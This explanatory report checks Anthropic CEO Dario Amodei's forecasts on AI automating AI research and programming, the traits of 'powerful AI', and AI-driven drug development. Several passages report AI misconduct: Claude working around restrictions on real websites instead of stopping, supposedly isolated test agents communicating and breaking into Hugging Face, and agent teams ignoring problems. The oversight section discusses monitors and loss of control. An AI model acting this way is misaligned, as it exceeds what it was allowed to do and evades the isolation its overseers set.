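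The more computing power limits progress, the more AI must be helping each researcher for progress to have doubled in speed, as METR estimated. This complicates the sceptics' argument from computing power. Staff at Anthropic now report a roughly twelvefold gain, close to Cotra's figure, though self-reports have been wrong before. Cotra's argument also depends on METR's estimate, and if progress has sped up by 1.4 times instead of two, the implied help to researchers is much smaller.

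The supply of computing power is not fixed either. Kwa notes that it is tripling each year, which by Greenblatt's rule would speed up research by about 1.6 times a year with no extra help from AI. A shortage of chips or electricity would remove much of that speedup, and Anthropic lists such a shortage among the ways that progress could stall.

AI can also make some experiments quicker. With each new model, Anthropic gives Claude the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the test is not evidence that real training runs could go 52 times faster.

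#### Research judgement

A more serious objection is that people still make the decisions that matter most, such as which problem to work on and when to abandon an approach. Anthropic's evidence on this is mixed. In one project, its agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open question in AI safety. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

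Anthropic also tested Claude on 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher was about to make a poor choice. Claude saw the work up to that point and suggested the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether Claude or the researcher had chosen better. Mythos Preview won 64% of the time, against 51% for the best model five months earlier. In a second set of 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Across both sets, Claude won roughly 40% of the time. Nobody knows how common each kind of moment is in ordinary research, so the improvement between models is more informative than the scores themselves.

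Favaro and Clark reply that brilliant ideas come years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. They say setting the direction makes up less than a tenth of the work. If it makes up 5% and AI does the rest ten times faster, then by the bottleneck formula the work would go about seven times faster, even if Claude never acquired any research taste. This reply is reasonable about working hours, but it doesn't account for the effects of bad choices. If a tired or overstretched researcher picks the wrong question, a thousand agents can waste a great deal of computing power on answering it.

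#### Diminishing returns

Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on a race between better researchers and harder problems. Suppose that each new generation of AI makes research r times faster, but the generation after it takes d times as much work to build. Then

time to the next generation = time to the last one × d / r.

If r = 2 and d = 1.5, a first wait of 12 months is followed by waits of 9 months and then about 7. Any number of later generations would fit within four years, so in practice some other limit would have to stop the process. If r = 1.2 and d is still 1.5, the waits grow from 12 months to 15 and then to about 19, so the loop slows down even though each generation is better than the last.

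We can't tell from one year of faster progress which case we are in. METR saw no clear bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was looking about a year ahead. The analysis behind METR's finding is largely redacted. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans, within a year. Mowshowitz reports that another forecaster, Benjamin Todd, extended Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Todd's dates fall within the window Amodei gave in January, but all these extrapolations assume that r stays ahead of d.

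### Oversight falling behind

Anthropic's leaders' main worry about the loop is that AI development could become too fast for people to follow. Code review is an early example. When Claude writes code faster than engineers can read it, the company can either wait for them or let Claude review it. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai. One employee said that on days when everything broke, they realised they had no idea what they had been doing.

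The problem would be worse if the model had a fault in its goals. Favaro and Clark accept that today's models occasionally behave in ways their makers did not intend. If such models train their successors, they could pass these faults on, and the faults could become more common and harder to understand until people lost control. The models might instead discover better ways of making AI safe, or be wise enough to stop. Favaro and Clark say this is among the things they are least certain about.

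In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that it "may lose visibility" into parts of its own work. To address this, its policy includes a plan, called "eyes on everything", to record critical development work and use AI to search the records for worrying behaviour by staff or other AI systems. Some monitoring of this kind is probably unavoidable, because a model can read far more than a person can. But an AI monitor may miss a fault that it shares with the model it is checking.

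The company also has strong commercial reasons to continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making "closing the loop" the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. This is hard to reconcile with the "if at all" that Amodei had written a month earlier.

In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had made Claude less effective at helping outside users develop frontier language models, as the programmer Willison (2026) noted on his blog. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, objected that a company that wants a slowdown and has the best model should keep its own organisation from using it. Anthropic's staff kept using Claude for their research, which METR estimated was still moving at about twice its old pace in October.

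## How the dated predictions have turned out

Amodei has twice predicted when AI would take over programming, which it would have to do before it could build its successors. One deadline has passed and the other falls in January 2027. He has also given a date for the first billion-dollar company with a single employee.

### AI writing 90% of the code

Amodei made the best-known forecast in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy think tank. In the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he says that AI will be writing 90% of the code "in three to six months" and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it writes "essentially all of the code".

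The deadline for 90% therefore fell between June and September 2025. The twelve-month claim ran to March 2026, but Amodei said only that this "may" happen, so no outcome could have proved him wrong. He also said that programmers would still have to choose the overall design and judge whether it was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as it was bad at such tasks, but eventually to take over those tasks too.

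Amodei's forecast was wrong by a wide margin if it was about everyone's code. That is the natural reading, since he was answering a question about jobs in general and didn't mention Anthropic's own code. AI wrote about 25% of Google's code in late 2024 and roughly 30% of Microsoft's in mid-2025, according to AI Productivity's *Dario Amodei Predicted AI Would Write All Code in 12 Months*. Microsoft would have had to triple its share in about three months to meet the forecast. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* also concluded in 2025 that the change had not reached the industry as a whole.

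Other company heads had been more cautious. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in April 2025 that AI might do half the development on one project within a year, according to Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025).

These company figures are too old to show where the industry stands in December 2026, because use has grown quickly since then. Anthropic found that on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, the proportion of projects with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

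A more generous reading applies the forecast only to Anthropic. About seven months after the interview, the AI safety group Redwood Research checked that version in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* and estimated that AI wrote around 50% of merged code, which is code that enters the company's shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached 90%.

Amodei described the result more favourably. He told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research was less troubled by the missed date than by his failure to admit it clearly. It advised people not to put much trust in his offhand figures and asked Anthropic to publish precise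 ones.

Anthropic has reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news item about the company's amended share prospectus.

| Date | Claude's share of Anthropic's code | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Anthropic |
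| About October 2025 | Around 50% | Redwood Research's estimate |
| May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Over 90% | Anthropic's prospectus |

Even at Anthropic, AI seems to have reached 90% about 14 to 18 months after the forecast, rather than the predicted three to six.

Amodei's prediction that AI would write "essentially all" code had come true by March 2026 for some individuals but not for Anthropic as a whole. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January 2026 that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had written no code himself for more than two months. *Claim Chowder* (2026), on the technology blog Daring Fireball, returned to the prediction, which had been saved for a year in the expectation that it would prove laughable. It concluded that Amodei was wrong mainly in stating it too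 glibly.

### What "written by AI" counts

Much of the disagreement comes from what people count as code. Redwood Research counted the kind of code that employees write or might have written, and left out training data that AI generates in bulk and short scripts that someone runs once and discards. If every useful script counted, AI's share of Anthropic's code in autumn 2025 was probably closer to 90% than 50%.

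The share of code written by AI is also not the share of engineers' work that AI has taken over. If an engineer still writes 100 lines a day by hand and AI adds 900 lines that nobody would otherwise have written, AI writes 90% of the code without taking over any of the engineer's work. For this reason, Redwood guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive with AI writing 90% of the code.

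By the third quarter of 2026, each Anthropic engineer was merging more than 45 times as much code as in 2024, up from eight times as much three months earlier, according to 金融界. Productivity is very unlikely to have grown fivefold in those three months, so the amount of code merged is a poor measure of how much more work engineers are getting done. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at only about twice the old rate.

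The figures of 45 times and 90% are also hard to reconcile. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of the code, people still wrote 4.5 times as much as they did in 2024, when they had much less help. More likely, Claude's real share is close to 98% (1 − 1/45), or some of the code credited to people came partly from AI. The two figures may also measure slightly different things.

Some readers have mistaken the share of code written by AI for a share of engineers. A widely shared post announced that 80% of Anthropic's engineers had "moved to agents", but State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* pointed out that the number described code. Amodei has said that a company in which Claude writes 90% of the code usually needs just as many engineers, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026). The engineers edit the code,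 write the hardest tenth or supervise groups of models. This part of the March 2025 forecast has held up well so far.

### Doing a software engineer's job from end to end

Amodei made a stronger prediction at Davos in January 2026. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, which was generated by speech-recognition software, he said "I don't know" and then that "we might be six to 12 months away" from the model doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do "end to end". The predicted period began in July 2026 and ends in late January 2027.

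Writing code is only part of an engineer's job, so the share of code AI writes isn't enough to judge this prediction. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives a better measure, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At "AI leads", the level just below full autonomy, a person gives a high-level instruction and supervises while AI does most of the work.

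The Chinese technology news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories within a larger hierarchy. Claude then analyzed how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it.

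Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did not have full autonomy in any of the work Anthropic measured.

If "most" means that AI leads more than half the work, Amodei's claim had not come true by August. If the share keeps rising by about four percentage points a month, it will reach roughly 47% at the end of January, so he might miss only narrowly. But the measure covers research as well as software engineering, and Claude may lead a larger share of the engineering alone. Claude was also rating the contribution of its own model family, and outsiders have no independent ratings for comparison.

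A looser reading, in which AI does most of the labour, already fits Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. But it also found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote, so people now build tools to keep track of the agents, which is still engineering work.

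Evidence from outside Anthropic is less favourable. OpenAI's agents failed three-quarters of complex coding tasks related to running its own models, which suggests they could not do most of an engineer's job there.

### A billion-dollar company with one employee

In May 2025, at Anthropic's first developer conference, Amodei predicted that the first billion-dollar company with one human employee would appear in 2026. The deadline is 31 December, a few weeks away, so it is too early to judge the prediction.

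Even then, people could dispute whether the prediction had come true. An investor who pays $10 million for 1% of a company values it at a billion dollars, regardless of its sales, and a founder with no employees may still depend on dozens of contractors. A much stricter test would require a billion dollars in annual sales and disclosure of the contractors' hours. Because the prediction concerns only the first such company, one highly unusual success would fulfill it but reveal little about how other businesses use AI.

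### The six properties in December 2026

By the date in Anthropic's submission to the White House, a model with all six properties is due about now.

#### Intelligence

AI has clearly reached the required level in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The best score was about 5% when that tier launched in July 2025. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

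Open problems were then resolved within weeks of each other. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). A startup's AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, was proved in November, also with AI.

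But Amodei's definition requires this level in *most* relevant fields, and the evidence in the others is much weaker. At Davos, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that mathematics and coding were easier to automate because one can check the output. A chemist may have to make a compound to find out whether a prediction was right. He also thought it much harder to come up with a good question or theory than to solve an existing conjecture. The autumn's results fit this distinction, since people had posed all three problems. The models also fell short on METR's tests of judgment and Epoch's tests on real work, which is consistent with his view.

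Some leading models also still give wrong answers when they should decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it did not get right, and declined to answer the rest. The same rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 but 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so current AI can largely avoid this fault. It is a serious fault in a supposed expert, because the user can't easily tell which answers to check.

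#### Interfaces and physical tools

Agents can already use a browser, a keyboard and other software, so most of the required interfaces exist. But Epoch's work tests suggest that agents generally don't use them more skillfully than the most capable humans.

The requirement about physical tools is the easiest to meet, since software has controlled laboratory equipment for decades. The hard part is running a good experiment with it, which tests intelligence.

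#### Working alone

METR's time horizon of 27 hours is more than three working days. Public models can therefore handle the tasks lasting "hours" in Amodei's definition and, at a modest standard of reliability, those lasting "days", but not yet those lasting "weeks".

The model must also ask for clarification when necessary. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most of them it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, and an employee who did that would not be ready to work unsupervised for a week.

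#### Copies and speed

杨 reported in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at the same time in August. That is far fewer than the millions in the definition of powerful AI, but the definition concerns how many copies the training chips could run, not how many one company uses for its own research. Anthropic has not published a figure for how many copies those chips could run.

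The evidence on speed is mixed. Agents write faster than their users can read. But Anthropic analysed just over a billion agent decisions from August, and if 30,000 agents ran all month, each made a decision about every 80 seconds. A person at a keyboard can match that rate, although one agent decision may produce a whole program. The comparison is too crude to rule out that agents work at ten times human speed, and it doesn't show that they work at a hundred times human speed.

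#### Working together

Copies of an AI model can now cooperate in large numbers, sometimes when they aren't supposed to. METR investigated an OpenAI cybersecurity test from July in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated on a message board. About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

Amodei assumed that copies of a model would collaborate as people do, and they seem to share some of people's failings. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on software and consulting tasks. Agents in teams checked less and ignored problems more often, apparently because each left the responsibility to others. Group discussion did not reliably help, but putting one agent in charge of safety did. This property is therefore partly met, and the shortfall may be due as much to how the agents are organised as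 to their ability.

### How well calibrated the forecasts have been

Amodei has been right about the direction, often when many others doubted him. His 2023 forecast about an hour's conversation with a model has come true by any ordinary reading. Claude's share of Anthropic's code rose from a few per cent to over 90% in about a year and a half. His 2025 forecast was closer to the truth than dismissing it as absurd would have been.

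He has been too optimistic about speed. If his middle estimate for 90% was four and a half months, the change took three to four times as long, even at his own company. Redwood Research interpreted his forecast as about a 65% chance that it would happen within six months. In autumn 2025, Redwood itself expected it to take nine to fifteen months, which was closer but perhaps still a little early.

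One forecast is far too little evidence for stretching his other dates by the same factor. Doing so would turn "one to two years" from January 2026 into three to eight years, with powerful AI arriving between 2029 and 2034. The Davos claim also looks likely to miss by much less. On the straight-line projection, Claude would lead half of Anthropic's AI research and development about 13 months after Davos, compared with a middle estimate of nine months.

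His stated confidence has varied more than his tone. In the March 2025 interview he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident of Nobel-level AI in two, three or perhaps four years, so by early 2029 at the latest. In February 2026 he gave about even odds of powerful AI by early 2029. He may have meant the earlier figure to cover the general trend rather than the date, but the two figures don't suggest that a year of rapid progress had made him surer of the timing.

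The largest errors come from treating Anthropic as typical. Its staff build the models, have strong reasons to try them widely and work mostly in software, where AI is strongest. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that the company could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy. That is plausible, but its lead could be one year or ten. Customers' spending on Claude suggests that the lead is still long outside programming. Businesses pay less than $75 a month on average for each Claude user who doesn't write code, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. Falling prices partly explain the low figure, but a company that had handed most of its office work to AI would probably be spending far more.

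## The predicted gains in biology and medicine

Amodei dates his medical forecasts from the arrival of powerful AI, so unlike his forecasts about programming, none has reached its deadline. For now we can only check his reasoning and look at how today's weaker AI is doing in drug development.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists use "marginal returns" to mean the extra output from one more worker or machine, which depends on what else is in short supply. Amodei gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes and so gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He wants people to ask, in the same way, how much being smarter would help with a particular task, and how soon.

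His own answer lies between two extremes. He doesn't believe that powerful AI would transform the world within days, because it would still have to build hardware and wait for experiments. He also rejects the view that it would add very little, since he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people would solve much faster. He lists five things that could hold back even a very smart AI:

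- The physical world is slow. Growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments take months, and studies of people take years or even decades.
- Data may be missing or poor. Biologists have plenty of measurements, but few that isolate one effect from the thousands of other things going on in a cell.
- Some systems are too complex to predict or untangle. Human metabolism is a mild case and chaotic systems are an extreme one.
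- People set limits through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials, which test treatments on patients. A well-behaved AI would respect many of these limits.
- The laws of physics are absolute.

Extra intelligence may help little in predicting a chaotic system. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, for example, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by roughly a thousand.

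Amodei expects many of the other limits to loosen over time. An AI might find ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, build instruments that collect better data, or help set up places where clinical trials involve less bureaucracy. This seems right in general, but his forecasts require the limits to loosen within five to ten years. If an AI took twenty years to get around them, the forecasts would be wrong even though the framework was right.

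### How CRISPR leads to a "compressed 21st century"

Many biologists have long doubted that AI would do much for their field. A common objection is that a program can analyse data better but can't improve the data itself ("garbage in, garbage out"). Amodei replies that he has in mind a virtual biologist that does nearly everything human biologists do. It would direct experiments as the head of a laboratory does and invent new ways to measure things, so it could produce better data as well as analyse it.

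His estimate of the speed-up is based on a small number of discoveries, roughly one a year, which he says arguably drive more than half of the progress in biology. Most are tools or techniques, such as CRISPR, which lets scientists edit genes at a chosen place. He guesses that such discoveries would come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented, creative scientists. One reason is that the same people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the projects were small or began as afterthoughts, so money was probably not the main constraint. Some discoveries also came much later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing.

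The CRISPR example benefits from hindsight, because it leaves out the other bacterial oddities of the 1980s that looked just as promising and led to nothing useful. An AI might have had to test many of them. AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is probably better evidence. It succeeded on a problem that people had worked on for decades with careful physical models, though Amodei grants that it is a narrow tool.

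Five to ten years at ten times the usual rate would produce 50 to 100 years of progress, which Amodei calls the "compressed 21st century". This assumes that all progress speeds up tenfold. If the big discoveries account for half of progress and only they speed up, the overall rate would be 5.5 times the usual one (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1), and five to ten years would produce roughly 27 to 55 years of progress. Amodei gets the higher figure because he believes almost everything else in biology and medicine follows from the big discoveries.

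He is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year. Scientists have to run and revise experiments a certain number of times to learn what they can't deduce, and more copies of the AI would not shorten the time this takes. But the copies could work on more questions at once, so he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years.

### The forecasts for disease, lifespan and the mind

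Amodei says his list of results follows no rigorous method and will almost certainly be wrong in its details.

| Forecast for 5–10 years after powerful AI | Detail or reservation |
|---|---|
| Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease | Drug-resistant strains that evolve quickly in hospitals may hold out |
| Elimination of most cancer | New cases and deaths could each fall by 95% or more, but some rare cancers may persist |
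| Very effective prevention and cures for genetic disease | Might use a more selective form of CRISPR |
| Prevention of Alzheimer's disease | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
| Better treatment of most other illnesses, such as diabetes and heart disease | Most seem easier than cancer or Alzheimer's |
| "Biological freedom" | More control over things like fertility, weight and appearance |
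| A human lifespan of about 150, double today's | Nobody may know within the period whether it has happened |

The cancer forecast is the easiest to compare with past progress. The US death rate from cancer fell by 1.5% a year between 2018 and 2022, according to official figures quoted by the Pacific Research Institute, an American think tank. At that pace, the rate would fall by about 78% in a century, and the predicted 95% cut would take almost 200 years, about twice the top of Amodei's range of 50 to 100 years of progress. To achieve that cut in ten years, the death rate would have to fall by about 26% a year.

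Part of the past decline in cancer deaths also had little to do with laboratory discoveries. Semafor's *Cancer death rates are falling* (2025) credits thousands of small advances in screening and treatment, and notes that the decline in smoking prevented millions of lung cancer deaths. But better treatment has greatly improved survival for some cancers. About 60% of American children with leukaemia survived for five years in 1975, and about 90% do now.

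The lifespan forecast is the most speculative. Lifeboat's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* (2025) reports that Amodei said at Davos in January 2025 that AI might double the human lifespan in five to ten years if doing so would otherwise take 100. The compressed century implies a doubling that soon only if it is about 100 years away without AI. His biological evidence is that some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%, which is well short of a doubling and is in a different species.

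He also suggests that people who live to 150 might reach "escape velocity", when medicine adds years to their lives faster than they use them up. Coombes's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* quotes him as saying there is "no guarantee this is biologically possible". When Patel asked the geneticist George Church when this might happen, Church said that people should take all such estimates, including his own, with a big grain of salt. Some scientists are as hopeful as Amodei. In FoundMyFitness' *Why AI Could Add Decades to Your Lifespan*, Derya Unutmaz discusses how the next ten years might add 50 years to a person's life. The concrete evidence in that source is much more modest: AI-designed proteins have improved markers of cell rejuvenation in laboratory experiments.

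Amodei applies the same reasoning to the brain. According to Losey's (2024) summary, *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'*, AI could probably cure most mental illness, and genetic prevention seems possible. Conditions that come from the structure of the brain, such as psychopathy, would be harder. AI would also help with everyday problems such as anxiety or a short temper, and moments of joy or insight could become more common. Amodei expects these gains to come partly from new drugs and from tools that record and alter the activity of many individual neurons. He also thinks research on artificial neural networks will help, because scientists can experiment on them without cutting into an animal's brain. Researchers found one computational mechanism in AI systems before others rediscovered it in mice. He thinks copying a person's mind into software is possible in principle,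 but probably not within the period.

In September 2026, Amodei forecast that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, or between 2031 and 2036. He gave personal reasons for his urgency. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He had given nearly the same dates in October 2024, when he put the full list 7 to 12 years away on an "aggressive" timeline. He now gives those dates as his ordinary forecast rather than as the fast case.

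### Why drug approval matters so much

*How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei says testing and approval alone typically take seven to eight years in both the United States and Europe. If discovering the drug takes five years before that, the whole process takes 12 to 13 years.

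| Case | Discovery | Testing and approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 years | 7.5 years | 12.5 years |
| Discovery ten times faster | 0.5 | 7.5 | 8 |
| Instant discovery | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Discovery ten times faster, testing twice as fast | 0.5 | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| Discovery ten times faster, testing in one year | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

A tenfold gain in discovery therefore saves only about a third of the total time. The June essay implies that powerful AI will arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028. If each drug then took eight years, the first ones would reach patients between mid-2035 and mid-2036, just before the end of the period covered by the September 2026 forecast. Researchers would have no time in that period to learn from a failed trial and try again.

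In 2024 Amodei assumed something like the last row of the table. He argued that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thought two months would have been enough.

The statistics support part of this argument. To compare the share of patients who recover with and without a drug, a trial needs roughly

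patients per group = 10.5 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. (The 10.5 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.) If 17% recover with the drug and 12% without it, each group needs about 1,000 people. If 70% recover with the drug, each group needs only about ten.

But this formula covers only whether a drug works. A trial must also look for rare harms, and a more effective drug does not reduce the number of patients needed for that. To be 95% sure that a side effect affects fewer than one patient in a thousand, researchers must treat about 3,000 patients and see no case of it.

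A recent psoriasis drug, zasocitinib, shows how slow the process can be even for a very effective treatment. In two late-stage trials, 69–71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11–13% of those on a placebo, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Its developers identified the compound in 2020, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects to decide on it in early 2027. Even with a priority review, that is about seven years, which is close to the usual time. The COVID vaccines had unusual urgency behind them because of the pandemic, but most of the diseases on Amodei's list are more like psoriasis in this respect.

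Amodei's June proposals aim to shorten this delay. He warns that without reform AI will "simply jam or overload" the system with new drugs. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI methods, so that they can adopt each method as soon as it works. AI could model how a drug moves through the body and what it does there, and predict toxic effects that researchers now test for in several animal species. It could select doses more accurately, so trials would test fewer doses. Trials would also need fewer volunteers if they compared treated patients with "synthetic control arms", which are groups modelled from existing data. He also asks for more flexible routes to fast approval for new treatments that work very well.

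His proposal on surrogate endpoints could save the most time. These are early signs, such as a substance in the blood, used in place of outcomes that take years to appear. They are almost unavoidable in trials of drugs against ageing, because waiting to see who reached 150 would take many decades. But a drug may improve the marker without helping the patient. In September 2026, scientists reported that rentosertib, an AI-designed lung drug, lowered patients' biological age on protein-based "clocks" (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI-designed lung disease drug lowers biological age markers in early trial*), but nobody yet knows whether those patients will live longer.

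### AI-designed drugs in trials

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. AIAIAI.FYI lists three drugs at an advanced stage.

| Drug and condition | Results so far | Stage and next date |
|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, psoriasis | Clear or nearly clear skin in 69–71% of patients, 11–13% on placebo | FDA decision in early 2027 |
| Rentosertib, lung scarring | After 12 weeks, patients on the top dose had gained 98.4 mL of lung capacity and those on a placebo had lost 20.3 mL (71 patients in all) | Phase 3 began in September 2026; main results expected October 2029 |
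| GB-0895, severe asthma | No Phase 3 results yet | Two Phase 3 trials of 786 people each; results expected late 2028 to early 2029 |

It isn't clear that zasocitinib should count. Its discoverer, Nimbus, combined machine learning with physics simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds against an already known protein. Nimbus's head of research has said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". Rentosertib has a stronger claim, since AI suggested both the protein to target and the molecule to use against it. But its trial was small and short, with 71 patients divided among several groups for 12 weeks.

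In its next trial, about 320 patients will each take rentosertib or a placebo for one year, but the main results are due three years after the trial began. Most of the other two years will presumably be spent finding patients at 47 hospitals and following them up. AI might help find patients faster, but it can't shorten the year of treatment unless regulators accept an earlier sign of success.

Drugs also have to pass each phase of testing. By the FDA's rough figures, about 70% pass Phase 1, which mainly tests safety. About 33% of those pass Phase 2, which tests whether the drug seems to work, and 25–30% of the remainder pass Phase 3, which tests it on a much larger group. About 6%, or one drug in sixteen, therefore pass all three. AI-discovered drugs have tended to do better than others in Phase 1, as Bilodeau reports, but the advantage may not last in later phases. Even if every drug passed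 Phase 1, the overall figure would rise only to about 9%, compared with about 19% if every drug passed Phase 2 instead.

AI has so far helped least in Phase 2 trials. Primack and Rychlewski (2026) report in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that a paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". AI has become good at finding drug candidates, but they face the same Phase 2 bottleneck as other drugs. Investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, but very few of their medicines have got past that phase. Some have failed outright, including Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS, which did not get beyond an early trial.

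So far, these results give little support to Amodei's claim that better discoveries will make trials much easier. They do not test his prediction of a compressed century, which requires powerful AI. Developers chose today's late-stage drugs years ago with much weaker tools.

### Objections from medicine, and one from the other side

In the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, the physician-scientist Emilia Javorsky argues that biology's complexity, poor data and badly designed incentives hold back cancer research more than a lack of intelligence does. She directs a programme at the institute, a non-profit that has called for a pause in AI development. Her *AI vs Cancer* also describes where AI does speed up research and what researchers and funders should change. In *F Cancer*, Marcus largely agrees with her and objects to treating technology as the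 answer to everything.

Amodei's list already includes complexity and poor data, so the disagreement there is about how quickly AI could overcome them. Primack and Rychlewski report that the biotech writer Derek Lowe doubts anyone can clean up and organise the existing cell data well enough for AI to use. Amodei could reasonably reply that a virtual biologist would run new experiments and collect better data, but those experiments would still take time. Javorsky's point about incentives is harder to answer. A company has little reason to pay for a trial of a cheap drug whose patent has expired, even if a very capable AI recommends it.

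Two investors quoted in the same article disagree about AI's likely effect. Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners expects AI to "fundamentally disrupt the industry" once it has more data on cells and populations, though he also wants regulatory reform and, eventually, quantum computers. Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital points out that the largest costs are in Phase 2 and 3 trials. He fears that AI will help with statistics and paperwork but not with setting up hundreds of trial sites and enrolling patients. That describes current tools well, but powerful AI could by definition do the negotiating and monitoring, since people can do that work remotely. Patients would still have to volunteer, and doctors would have to examine them.

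KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* describes companies' efforts to find out sooner which drugs will fail by simulating trials before running them on people. The savings could be large. Novartis lost $30 billion in market value when its muscular dystrophy drug failed a late-stage trial in 2026. If these simulations became reliable, they would help with Phase 2, where most of the possible improvement lies.

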